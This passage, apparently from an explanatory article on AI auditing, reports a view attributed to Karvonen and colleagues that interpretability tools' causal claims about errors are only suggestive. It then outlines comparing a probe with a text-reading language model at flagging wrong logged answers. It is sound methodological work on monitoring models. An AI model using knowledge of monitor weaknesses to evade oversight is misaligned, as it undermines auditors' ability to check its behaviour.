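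The result weakens the case for trusting a tool's account of why an error happened. Karvonen and colleagues say that such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence, and that most case studies in Anthropic's safety reports don't show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. To compare a probe with reading the text, an auditor can have a capable language model rank the same logged answers by how likely they seem to be wrong, using only the text. If the probe and the text-reading model each flag 6,500 answers, the auditor can hand-check random samples of the answers that only one of them flagged to see which finds more errors.
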